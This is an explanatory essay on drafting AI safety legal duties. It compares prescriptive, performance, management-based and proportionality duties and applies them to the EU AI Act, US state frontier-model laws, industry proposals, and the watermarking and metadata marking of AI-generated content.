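# Specifying AI safety obligations: named techniques or proportionate effect

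## The ways a safety duty can be written

AI safety obligations are legal duties that require companies developing artificial intelligence to reduce the risk of serious harm from their systems. A legislature can write such a duty by naming what the developer must do, such as run a particular test or embed a particular kind of watermark. It can also demand an effect, often one "proportionate to the risk", and leave the method to the developer. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the second approach to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid but did not specify how. The European Union and three American states now have duties in force or on the way for developers of the most capable AI models, and regulators, auditors and courts will have to interpret their wording.

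### One danger, four duties

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's security team could use it to repair the hospital's systems, and an attacker could use it to break into them. A legislature that wants the company to guard against the attacker could write the duty in at least four ways.

A named-technique duty specifies the method, tool or procedure a developer must use. Such a duty might read: "The developer shall train the model to refuse requests for help with breaking into computer systems, and shall run a filter that screens every request and answer." Duties of this kind are also commonly called prescriptive, design or technology-based standards. An inspector only has to check whether the company did the training and switched on the filter. The company has complied even if attackers discover a phrasing that gets past both. A company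 with a better idea must still use the named techniques.

A required-result duty, also known as a performance or outcome-based standard, sets a result and leaves the method open. For example, a law might say, "The developer shall not release the model unless, with its safeguards on, it completes fewer than one in a hundred of the intrusion tasks in the regulator's test." The developer might meet this limit through refusal training, a filter, or the removal of hacking material from the training data. The duty's effectiveness depends heavily on the test, because a model can pass and still be dangerous if the tasks bear little resemblance to real attacks.

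A safety-plan duty, which regulation scholars call management-based regulation, might read, "The developer shall assess how the model could help an attacker break into networks, write a plan for controlling that risk, and follow the plan." It does not prescribe specific safeguards or a required score. The company breaks the law if it has no plan, if the plan omits something the law requires it to contain, or if the company does not follow it. A company that follows a thin plan may still comply, unless the statute sets minimum requirements for the plan's content.

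A proportionality duty might read, "The developer shall take safeguards against intrusion that are proportionate to the likelihood and severity of the harm, taking account of their cost." A model that can only explain textbook attacks may need few safeguards, while one that finds unknown flaws and exploits them unaided needs much stronger ones. The same wording covers both models without amendment, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular filter is adequate.

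These versions differ in practice in who makes the technical judgement and when. If the law names a technique, the legislature makes that judgement once, in advance, for every company. If it requires a result, the legislature chooses the measure and the level, and the company works out how to reach that level. Under a safety-plan duty, the company makes most of the judgement, and must do so in writing before anything goes wrong. Under a proportionality duty, the company judges first and a regulator or court judges again later, possibly after an attack the company did not foresee.

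### From pure design to pure performance

Few real rules are as clear-cut as the four sentences. The article by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead grew out of a workshop where American regulators and researchers regarded design standards and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum. A rule's place on it depends on how much discretion the regulated company keeps. A "pure" design standard dictates exactly how to comply, and a "pure" performance standard sets only the goal. Most rules fall somewhere between. The US Federal Railroad Administration, for example, requires passenger cars to be designed so that parts of the car absorb some of the force of a crash, and it also sets how much force those parts must absorb in crash tests. An equivalence clause also moves a rule towards the middle, by letting a company replace the named technique if it shows that its own method does comparably well.

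A rule's label is a poor guide to its place on the spectrum. A railway can have a duty to keep trackside plants from becoming "a fire hazard" or blocking the view, or a duty to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but the first leaves much more to the judgement of the railway and the inspector. A prescribed method of proof can also reduce discretion. A nuclear plant may in principle be free to choose how it reaches an overall level of safety, but have to use a prescribed computer-modelling method to show that it has done so. An AI regulator would impose a similar constraint if it set a required result for network intrusion and then prescribed the test tasks, the software tools that testers give the model and the statistics for interpreting the scores. The developer could still choose its safeguards but would have little other discretion.

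How close the required result is to the harm also matters. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead contrast a duty to prevent injuries from air crashes with a duty to give aircraft enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. The engine rule is narrower and leaves less choice. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written for regulators of high-hazard industries, separates rules aimed at one link in the chain of causes from rules aimed at the ultimate problem, such as the American duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards. For the hacking model, a rule that no attack may succeed with the model's help targets the ultimate problem. A rule requiring a certain score on a set of intrusion tasks targets one link, and the score is a stand-in for what the public cares about.

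AI policy writing often uses a scale from rules to principles, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between methods and results. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places "AI systems should be safe and secure" at the high-level principles end. Its examples of specific rules include a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The scale measures how precise a requirement is, not whether it controls methods or results. The three-foot rule for trackside plants, for example, is very precise but lets the railway choose between shears and weedkiller. A drafter therefore has to decide both what kind of thing to require and how exactly to describe it.

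Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, treat planning duties as a third type of regulation, rather than a point on the line between design and performance. They divide an organisation's work into three stages: planning, acting, and producing outputs that affect other people. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage, technology-based rules at the acting stage, and performance-based rules at the output stage. Their main example is food safety. American meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at each step of production, pick the points at which they can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The government requires these steps, but the company chooses the limits.

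Such plans vary in how binding they are. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer describe required companies to write plans for using less of them, but not to carry the plans out. A safety-plan duty in the sense used here includes the obligation to follow the plan. The National Academies observe that a company under such a duty may choose its own safeguards but may not substitute some other activity for the required analysis and planning. They also warn that some professionals call planning duties "performance-based" as well. Two people who agree on "performance-based regulation" for AI may therefore want quite different laws. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) explicitly recommend planning duties for AI because they think the technology is too varied and changes too much for fixed rules.

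Coglianese and Lazer's scheme has no separate stage for a proportionality duty. Like a duty to use a named technique, a proportionality duty governs how the company acts, but it does not specify the action. How much the company must do depends on the harm that would otherwise follow.

### Statutes, codes and standards

A safety duty is rarely all in one document. A legislature passes a statute, and an agency may then issue regulations under it, which are also binding. (In European usage, an EU "Regulation" is itself legislation, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council.) Codes of practice and technical standards are a layer below regulations and more detailed. Companies usually don't have to follow them, but a statute may reward those that do. A short, open duty in a statute can therefore end up tied to a technique named in a code or standard two layers below. Coglianese, Nash and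 Olmstead noted that non-binding codes sometimes become, in effect, the prescriptions that a performance standard was supposed to replace.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has all of these layers, though much of the lowest arrived late. Its duties for general-purpose models, those that can serve many different uses, began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, with additional duties for the most advanced, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Developers of those models must evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A code of practice fills in the detail. In the *First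 Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues described the code as a bridge until technical standards exist, and stated that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. Standards carry more legal weight because, under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a model that meets an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity.

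In the United States, the duties come from state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will manage severe risks, so these laws mainly impose safety-plan duties. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Illinois law follows a year later, although *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) puts the start of its framework and audit duties at January 2028. The federal government may still intervene. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws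 that are not "minimally burdensome".

### Trigger, conduct and proof

Whatever its form, a duty has a trigger, which brings a developer or model under it; a required conduct; and some provision for proof. A drafter can make each of these specific or open, whatever the choice for the other two. For the model that finds software flaws, the options might look like this:

| Part of the duty | Specific wording | Open wording |
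|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any model that could materially help an attacker enter a network |
| Conduct | Run a filter on every request and answer | Take proportionate safeguards against intrusion |
| Proof | Send the regulator an independent audit report every year | Be able to show, on request, that the safeguards are adequate |

California's statute is specific about which developers it covers but leaves the required conduct fairly open. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* (2026), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company can calculate whether the law covers it, but not what a good risk framework contains. The trigger also has a weakness, because the amount of computing used to train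 a model is only a rough sign of whether the model can break into a network.

A trigger can instead depend on what the model can do. The first draft of the EU code suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if testers find that its model has a certain capability. Specified indicators show whether the developer has met the requirement. This ties the duty more closely to the danger, but it opens every test to dispute, because a developer that doubts the result has a reason to contest the trigger as well as the safeguards.

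Illinois is more specific about proof. Its law requires the leading developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, but the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The audit's precision therefore depends on how precisely the company wrote its commitments. The EU code addresses this problem by requiring developers, in advance, to define measurable risk tiers and decide which are acceptable. Developers choose the level themselves, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, fixing it early keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

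### Two meanings of proportionality

Lawyers use "proportionality" for a limit on public power. Courts in Europe ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, necessary to reach it, and not excessively burdensome in relation to what it achieves. In safety law, the same word, or a similar one such as "reasonable" or "adequate", describes how much a company must do. The courts' test limits what the state may demand of a company, while a proportionality duty sets a minimum for the company's own safeguards.

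The first draft of the EU code shows how easily the two meanings of proportionality can be confused. Under the heading "Proportionality to Risks", Oliver and colleagues wrote that the code's measures should be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, which is the courts' test. The first application they listed, however, was close to the company's yardstick: measures should be more stringent for more significant risks, and for uncertain risks of severe harm. Both ideas made sense for people drafting rules for others. But a developer that used the three-part test to measure its own duty would drop any safeguard that wasn't strictly necessary, when it should be asking whether its safeguards together are strong enough. The draft also had a separate principle of proportionality to a company's size, with simpler compliance for small firms. Small firms may be less able to bear the cost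 of compliance, but their models may be just as capable of breaking into hospital computer systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, separates what a provider must do from whether the law itself is proportionate. It bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to its preamble, the ban extends to systems not intended for that purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as possible measures but requires none of them. It does not use the word "proportionate" when describing the provider's duty. Two paragraphs later, the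 legislators use the word to defend the ban as a proportionate interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because it requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers whose systems have other purposes.

A court can strike down or narrow a duty that does not serve its aim, that a milder rule could replace, or that burdens companies out of proportion to the benefit. A legislature that names a technique therefore needs some evidence that the technique works, and one that writes an open duty needs to be able to show how the burden is limited.

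## Choosing how specific to be and who fills in the detail

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the choice between naming a technique, requiring a result and requiring a plan depends on how much firms differ and what an inspector can measure. Naming a technique works best when firms are alike and their problem has a known remedy, since one instruction then suits nearly all of them. If firms differ but an inspector can measure the outcome at reasonable cost, the regulator can require a result and let each firm decide how to achieve it. Requiring a plan suits the remaining cases, where firms are too varied for one remedy and nobody can measure the result well enough to enforce it.

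A drafter has to apply these conditions to each duty separately. For the model that finds software flaws, developers have no complete remedy against misuse. Schuett and colleagues note that "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past a model's safeguards, can survive extensive testing before release. Test scores are also a weak guide to real attacks, so the conditions favour requiring a plan. A specific instruction is better suited to a duty to report the theft of a copy of the model, because every developer can send the same form by the same deadline. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US government, suggests that developers report such incidents within 15 days.

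Under a planning duty, the legislature doesn't have to specify the safeguard, but someone still has to judge whether the plan is good enough. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that these duties involve regulators with companies far more closely than other forms of regulation do, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and because "good management" is ambiguous.

### Questions for the drafter

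Schuett and colleagues, in a chapter they published in 2024 and revised in August 2025, offer a finer procedure. It first sets an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, then decides whether the legislature, an agency or a standards body should write the detail. Four questions set the limit:

- How well do experts understand the risk? A specific rule needs a known chain of events from the model to the harm, some ability to predict how the risk will change, and reasonable agreement among experts.
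- Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risk? Established best practices are a good sign. Conduct that has to vary a lot between companies or settings is a bad one.
- How important is legal certainty? Specific wording usually helps companies plan and invest, although a long list of technical rules can also be expensive to follow.
- Do the companies' interests match the public's? If they do, companies can be left to interpret a broad duty. If they don't, the law needs either specific instructions or close supervision.

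Another four help to choose the author:

- Who has the expertise and information, and who could acquire them?
- How often will the detail need revision, and how quickly can each body revise it? Statutes usually take longest, but standards bodies that work by consensus can be slow too.
- Do the body's own interests match the aim? An agency may care only about avoiding accidents, while a standards body full of industry representatives may care mostly about compliance costs.
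- Can the body that hands over the task supervise the one that receives it, and take the task back?

The answers can conflict. For frontier AI, uncertainty about the risks is a reason for broad wording, while the gap between company and public interests may be a reason for specific wording. Schuett and colleagues do not say how to weigh these considerations and call their framework "a rather coarse tool". They propose keeping most duties broad for now and having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies interpret them. The duties would become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise.

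American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and shifting towards broader ones from the 1990s. The specific requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, yet many considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI. Early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the US military had developed it first.

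### Verdicts on nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues tried their questions on nine practices that the British government had listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. Their verdicts vary a good deal:

| Practice | How specific | Who fills in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that ties safeguards to the model's capabilities | Broad | Developers, under the regulator's eye |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Broad at every level | Developers |
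| Reporting to government and others | Quite specific | Mainly regulators |
| Security against theft and leaks | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Regulators for software flaws, standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific where existing standards carry over, otherwise broader | Standards bodies, with close oversight of companies |
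| Research on AI risks | Broad, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for priorities, standards bodies for access |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | Standards bodies for objectives, developers for methods |
| Controls on training data | Broad | Developers, perhaps with methods that standards bodies recommend |

To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to draw out its full ability, for example by giving it software tools, trying different prompts or training it further. Specialists call this elicitation, and it can raise a model's measured performance significantly. The best method differs between models, and the people who built a model usually know most about it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want a broad testing duty even in voluntary standards, and advise against prescribing a detailed testing regime. The broadest duty would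 require "adequate methods" for testing a system's properties. A slightly narrower one could specify which kinds of capability to test for, require outsiders to take part and require developers to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model.

For reporting, by contrast, regulators can write much of the detail themselves. Governments have a fairly clear idea of what information they need, and many developers already publish "model cards", short documents describing a model and its tests. Companies also have a reason to withhold information, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Regulators collect information routinely and are less open to industry influence than standards bodies.

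Security falls between the two. The right controls depend on how a company has built its systems, and researchers are still unsure which AI-specific attacks are feasible and which defences work, so a very specific rule could easily be wrong. But experts have written fairly prescriptive guidance on AI security. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to the national security community, which has long experience with sophisticated attackers and knowledge, some of it classified, that many companies lack. A regulator writing a security duty can therefore draw on expertise that it could not find for a testing duty.

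Schuett and colleagues initially say that requirements for marking AI-generated content "should plausibly be rather specific", because neighbouring fields already have standards. One is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on records of where content came from. But they also say that new problems, such as attributing content to AI agents, need new standards, which should be somewhat abstract because best practices do not exist yet. They warn that watermarks do not reliably survive tampering, and they ultimately favour a broader duty with more oversight, to draw on the companies' expertise. A legislature could cite them to support requiring an established format for provenance records, but not to support writing one watermarking technique into a statute.

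### What a specific rule costs and saves

Specific wording moves work from the people who apply a law to the people who draft it. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, lawmakers set the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator sets much of the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what they did. A "standard" here means a broad duty, not a technical standard. A rule costs more to write because somebody has to research the right answer in advance. A broad duty costs more each time a company needs advice about it or a regulator has to apply it. The case for a specific rule is therefore stronger when the same question comes up often.

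Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a rule prescribing how to test models for hacking ability costs $20 million to research and write, and $0.2 million per case to apply. A broad duty to test adequately costs $2 million to write and $1 million per case, counting both the developer's and the regulator's work. The rule costs $18 million more at the start and saves $0.8 million per case. Dividing 18 by 0.8 gives 22.5, so the rule becomes cheaper with the 23rd case. If ten developers each come up for judgement twice a year, there are 20 cases a year:

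| Time before the rule is out of date | Cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the broad duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | $24 million | $22 million |
| Two years | 40 | $28 million | $42 million |
| Three years | 60 | $32 million | $62 million |

The rule is slightly worse than the alternative if it lasts one year, but much better if it lasts three. The number of developers matters as much as the pace of technology. With five developers judged once a year, the rule would have to last about four and a half years to break even. This makes a rule harder to justify for frontier AI, where a law may cover only a few companies and testing methods change quickly.

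The cost of revising the rule also matters. At 20 cases a year, the rule saves $16 million annually in applying the law, so yearly updates are worth making if each costs less than that. An agency that can amend one part of a rule for $5 million is therefore better placed to use specific wording than a legislature that has to reopen the whole statute.

A broad duty can also become cheaper with use, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons so that later developers can rely on earlier decisions. If the first ten cases cost $1 million each and those decisions cut the cost of each later case to $0.5 million, the rule needs 44 cases to pay for itself instead of 23.

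These calculations leave out the harm from a wrong rule. If the prescribed test misses dangerous abilities or wastes developers' time, and this costs at least $0.8 million more per case than a broad duty would have, the rule never pays for itself. For a risk of mass casualties, this harm could easily outweigh all the administrative costs. The calculations are most useful for duties such as reporting, where a badly chosen form does limited damage.

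### Seven assumptions, tested against 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their preference for broad duties on seven assumptions and accept that more specific rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

They start from the view that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. There is now considerable agreement on which risks to cover. Anthropic proposes four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants firmer federal rules, gives a similar list in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), but adds harmful manipulation and widens the weapons category to include chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) covers much the same risks. A statute can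 therefore name the main risks, but the speed of change is still a problem. ARI wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, because progress there could outrun any fixed schedule for reviewing standards.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that many safety practices are immature, which is still true of testing. Anthropic describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as "young". Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A system built for one task, such as screening tenants, gives testers a clear target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. A general-purpose model gives them none of these, and its behaviour can change with fine-tuning or a different prompt. Documentation practices are more mature. Anthropic, OpenAI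 and ARI all want published safety frameworks and regular reports, and a legislature could already specify much of what these must contain.

Even advocates of firmer rules support the third assumption, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. ARI says that developers have the deepest technical expertise and would have the government draw on their practices when it sets minimum standards. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the government could require it of everyone in the next round of standards. This could discourage invention, since a developer might not want to demonstrate a safeguard that it will then have to maintain, but it could also encourage invention if the safeguard would cost competitors more.

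The chapter assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three top companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years. ARI is campaigning for a law and does not list the episodes there, so its statement is weaker evidence than a documented history would be. Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether differing interests are a reason to prefer broad duties or specific ones, because a company with the wrong incentives may read a broad duty in its own favour but may also look for loopholes in a specific one.

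The assumption that regulators lack expertise and information still seems right, although a legislature could change that by paying for the staff. In the United States, the natural candidate for a regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models before release. OpenAI says the immediate priority should be to build up CAISI's expertise, capacity and credibility. A company facing oversight has a reason to say so, but ARI, which wants much more oversight, also says that government examiners would need dedicated funding and hiring powers.

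The sixth assumption, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, has become more doubtful. The regulator ARI proposes would do both, and it could base its first standards on commitments that developers have already published, since choosing among existing practices takes less knowledge than inventing new ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds a political reason to start with existing practices, which is that American state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Assessment without published criteria has also caused problems. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, using criteria that ARI describes as "unspecified". Other developers can learn very little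 from such decisions about what the government will accept.

Certainty about when the government may stop a release now matters more than Schuett and colleagues' chapter allowed for. The chapter assumes that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They can afford the lawyers, since Anthropic's proposed law would cover only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. But a blocked release may cost them far more than legal advice. OpenAI asks for "regulatory certainty", and one of the limits Anthropic suggests would allow the regulator to act only on a fixed list of violations.

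A drafter in late 2026 can therefore be more specific than Schuett and colleagues were about which risks to assess, what to report and when, and on what grounds the government may intervene. Their case for leaving test methods and technical safeguards open remains strong.

### The case for planning duties

Coglianese and Crum would rely on planning duties for AI in general. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a road already mapped. They compare planning duties to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom but works only while someone holds it. They argue that regulation has to generalise, which depends on products being reasonably stable and causing harm in well-understood ways. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, might not prevent discrimination, because a model can infer much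 the same information from postal codes. The ban could also stop developers from checking their models for bias.

Besides the risk assessment and the plan, Coglianese and Crum would let the law require adversarial testing, outside audits or a regulator's approval of the plan, with stricter requirements for systems that have already caused problems. They suggest that outside review of a company's plan might have led to more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They would also allow specific rules where the remedy is obvious. A regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for self-harm instructions, and an AI-assisted braking system could take the same test as any other brakes.

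The argument from variety is strongest for AI as a whole and weaker for frontier laws, which cover a few companies and a short list of catastrophic risks. Those companies still differ in how they test and protect their models, but a regulator could realistically study all of them.

There is some evidence from other industries that planning duties reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear (2007), who found reduced toxic air pollution in American states that required plants to plan how to prevent it, and Minor and Parrett (2017), who found fewer foodborne illnesses after hazard planning became compulsory. In industrial safety, the evidence comes from case studies. Coglianese and Lazer used these, along with cases from food and the environment, to argue that planning duties can be effective. Coglianese and Crum do not say how large the reductions were or how long they lasted, and they warn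 that good results are "never guaranteed". How long reductions last matters to a drafter because a company's first plan may find the easy improvements, while later plans may become routine paperwork.

As Coglianese and Crum report them, neither finding compares a planning duty with a named technique aimed at the same hazard, so they are evidence that requiring plans can help, but not that it works better than a specific rule. The findings also concern pollution and food poisoning, which are common enough to count from year to year. A law meant to prevent an AI-assisted attack on a power grid may go years without such an event, and during that time neither the regulator nor the company can tell from outcomes whether the plans are working.

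### When technology-specific law is justified

Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on the uses and consequences of AI, and to write technical properties into law only if three conditions hold. Technology-neutral regulation must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. The benefits of technology-specific regulation must outweigh its harms. These conditions concern which systems a law covers, for example through a threshold of computing power, not which safeguards it requires.

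Wang and colleagues give European law on genetically modified crops as an example of what can go wrong. The law covered plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes, to breed crops with similar commercial traits. These crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered. Wang and colleagues still see advantages in technology-specific law. Officials can easily verify a technical property and act before a dangerous system reaches the public, which matters when the harm could not be undone later.

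A drafter can ask the same questions about a named safeguard. Suppose a bill would require developers to filter every request for help with breaking into computers. The risk is severe and comes from the model's own abilities, so that condition is met. It is less clear that a general duty would be impractical, since a developer could also limit access or remove the ability in training. The filter may also refuse the hospital's security team along with the attacker. Given these answers, the drafter should leave the method open or name the filter only as one way to comply.

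Naming the filter might not provide much certainty either. Wang and colleagues give the example of a law that requires an output filter to achieve fairness, which leaves the difficult judgement to whoever applies it.

### What advocates and developers want

ARI calls for a "rules-based" federal law, but its detailed proposal is closer to a safety-plan duty with a government-set minimum. Developers would still write their own frameworks. For each risk, they would have to explain how they test and why those tests are sufficient, give thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and state when they will notify the government. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but could never lower the safety margin set in the previous cycle.

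ARI separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough. Private examiners might eventually help to check compliance, once there is a healthy market for their services, which ARI says doesn't exist yet. ARI would always leave it to the government to decide whether a framework is good enough. This addresses the main weakness of the existing state laws, which do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. But it depends heavily on the regulator's expertise, because an agency that can't tell a good framework from a bad one will set the minimum badly.

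The developers' own proposals specify which documents they must produce but leave the methods largely open. Anthropic would require a public risk report at least every six months, yearly certification that the company has followed its framework, and a review by an independent evaluator. Its security requirement is broader, saying that protection should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". OpenAI wants published frameworks and yearly outside audits, and would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead.

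This pattern largely matches what Schuett and colleagues conclude about reporting and testing. It also suits the companies, which would keep control of the expensive technical decisions. That is a reason to check the companies' arguments, but not enough to reject them. A legislature could test OpenAI's proposal by asking who would decide that CAISI is ready, and by what date. Without an answer, the compulsory evaluation might never begin.

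The leaders of the three companies disagree more about who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the start. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by industry and oversees American brokers under federal supervision. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of market access.

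The standards body Hassabis proposed would also create benchmarks for measuring dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). If a law then required developers to pass those benchmarks, the body would in effect decide how strict the law was. The idea has had some official attention. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report from July 2026 that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

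By the criteria Schuett and colleagues use to decide who should write the detail, such a body would probably do well on expertise, since it could draw on the companies' staff, and it might revise its tests faster than a legislature could. Its weakness is that the companies it tests would pay for it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes giving the task to a neutral technical agency instead, with independent auditors applying its standards and a government body issuing licences. Under either arrangement, the regulator could use a safeguard that Schuett and colleagues suggest, letting another body write the detail but deciding itself whether following that detail counts as complying with the law.

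## Naming a technique: the case of marking AI-generated content

Schuett and colleagues favoured a fairly broad duty to mark AI-generated content, with more detail where standards already existed. The European Union now has a similar arrangement, with a broad article in the AI Act and a voluntary code that names techniques.

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as the technology allows. The standard a provider must meet depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the duty applies to new systems from 2 August 2026 and, after a postponement, to older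 ones from 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

This wording rules out some methods. A caption that only people can read isn't machine-readable, and software that guesses from an image's appearance whether AI made it leaves the image unmarked. But the article doesn't specify where to put the mark, how much editing it must survive or whose software must be able to read it.

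The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, answers some of these questions. Companies do not have to sign it, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It gives each of the four qualities a meaning:

- Effective: people can get access to the result of a check and understand it.
- Reliable: the detector makes few errors in telling the provider's content from other content.
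- Robust: detection still works after ordinary changes, such as compression or cropping, and the provider has assessed how well the marks resist deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: people can check content from different companies, whichever marking technique each company uses.

Signatories must normally apply two kinds of mark, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique has all four qualities.

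### How the techniques work

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. Under the Code, the provider records in the metadata that AI generated or altered the content, adds the time and signs the record. To sign it, the provider's software computes a short digest of the data and transforms the digest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed data.

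Signed metadata is very reliable when it is present, and it is the only one of the techniques with established standards for interoperability. The Code does not name a standard, but ComplexDiscovery reports that Brendan Quinn, who runs the news-technology standards body IPTC, thinks only the C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, currently meets the Code's criteria. A company that follows the Code's neutral wording may therefore have little choice in practice. However, metadata is not very robust. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and plain text in a chat window has nowhere to store any.

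A watermark is part of the content. In an image, the provider makes slight changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model is made more likely to choose a word from one of them, the preferred group. The detector then counts how many preferred words the text contains.

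This is why length matters. Suppose that, on average, 50% of the words in unmarked text are preferred words, compared with 60% in marked text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.

| Length | Preferred tokens, unmarked text | Preferred tokens, marked text | Chance that an unmarked text reaches the marked average |
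|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 tokens | 400 | 480 | About 1 in 100 million |

With these invented figures, a detector that checked a million unmarked texts of 200 tokens would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of them. It would also miss about half of the marked texts, because half fall below the average for marked texts. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking because, according to its glossary, current techniques achieve at least "a basic level of reliability" only from that length. A short chat reply may therefore carry no mark. For longer plain text, the watermark is the only mandatory mark. Providers may limit access to the detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because a weak result could mislead the public.

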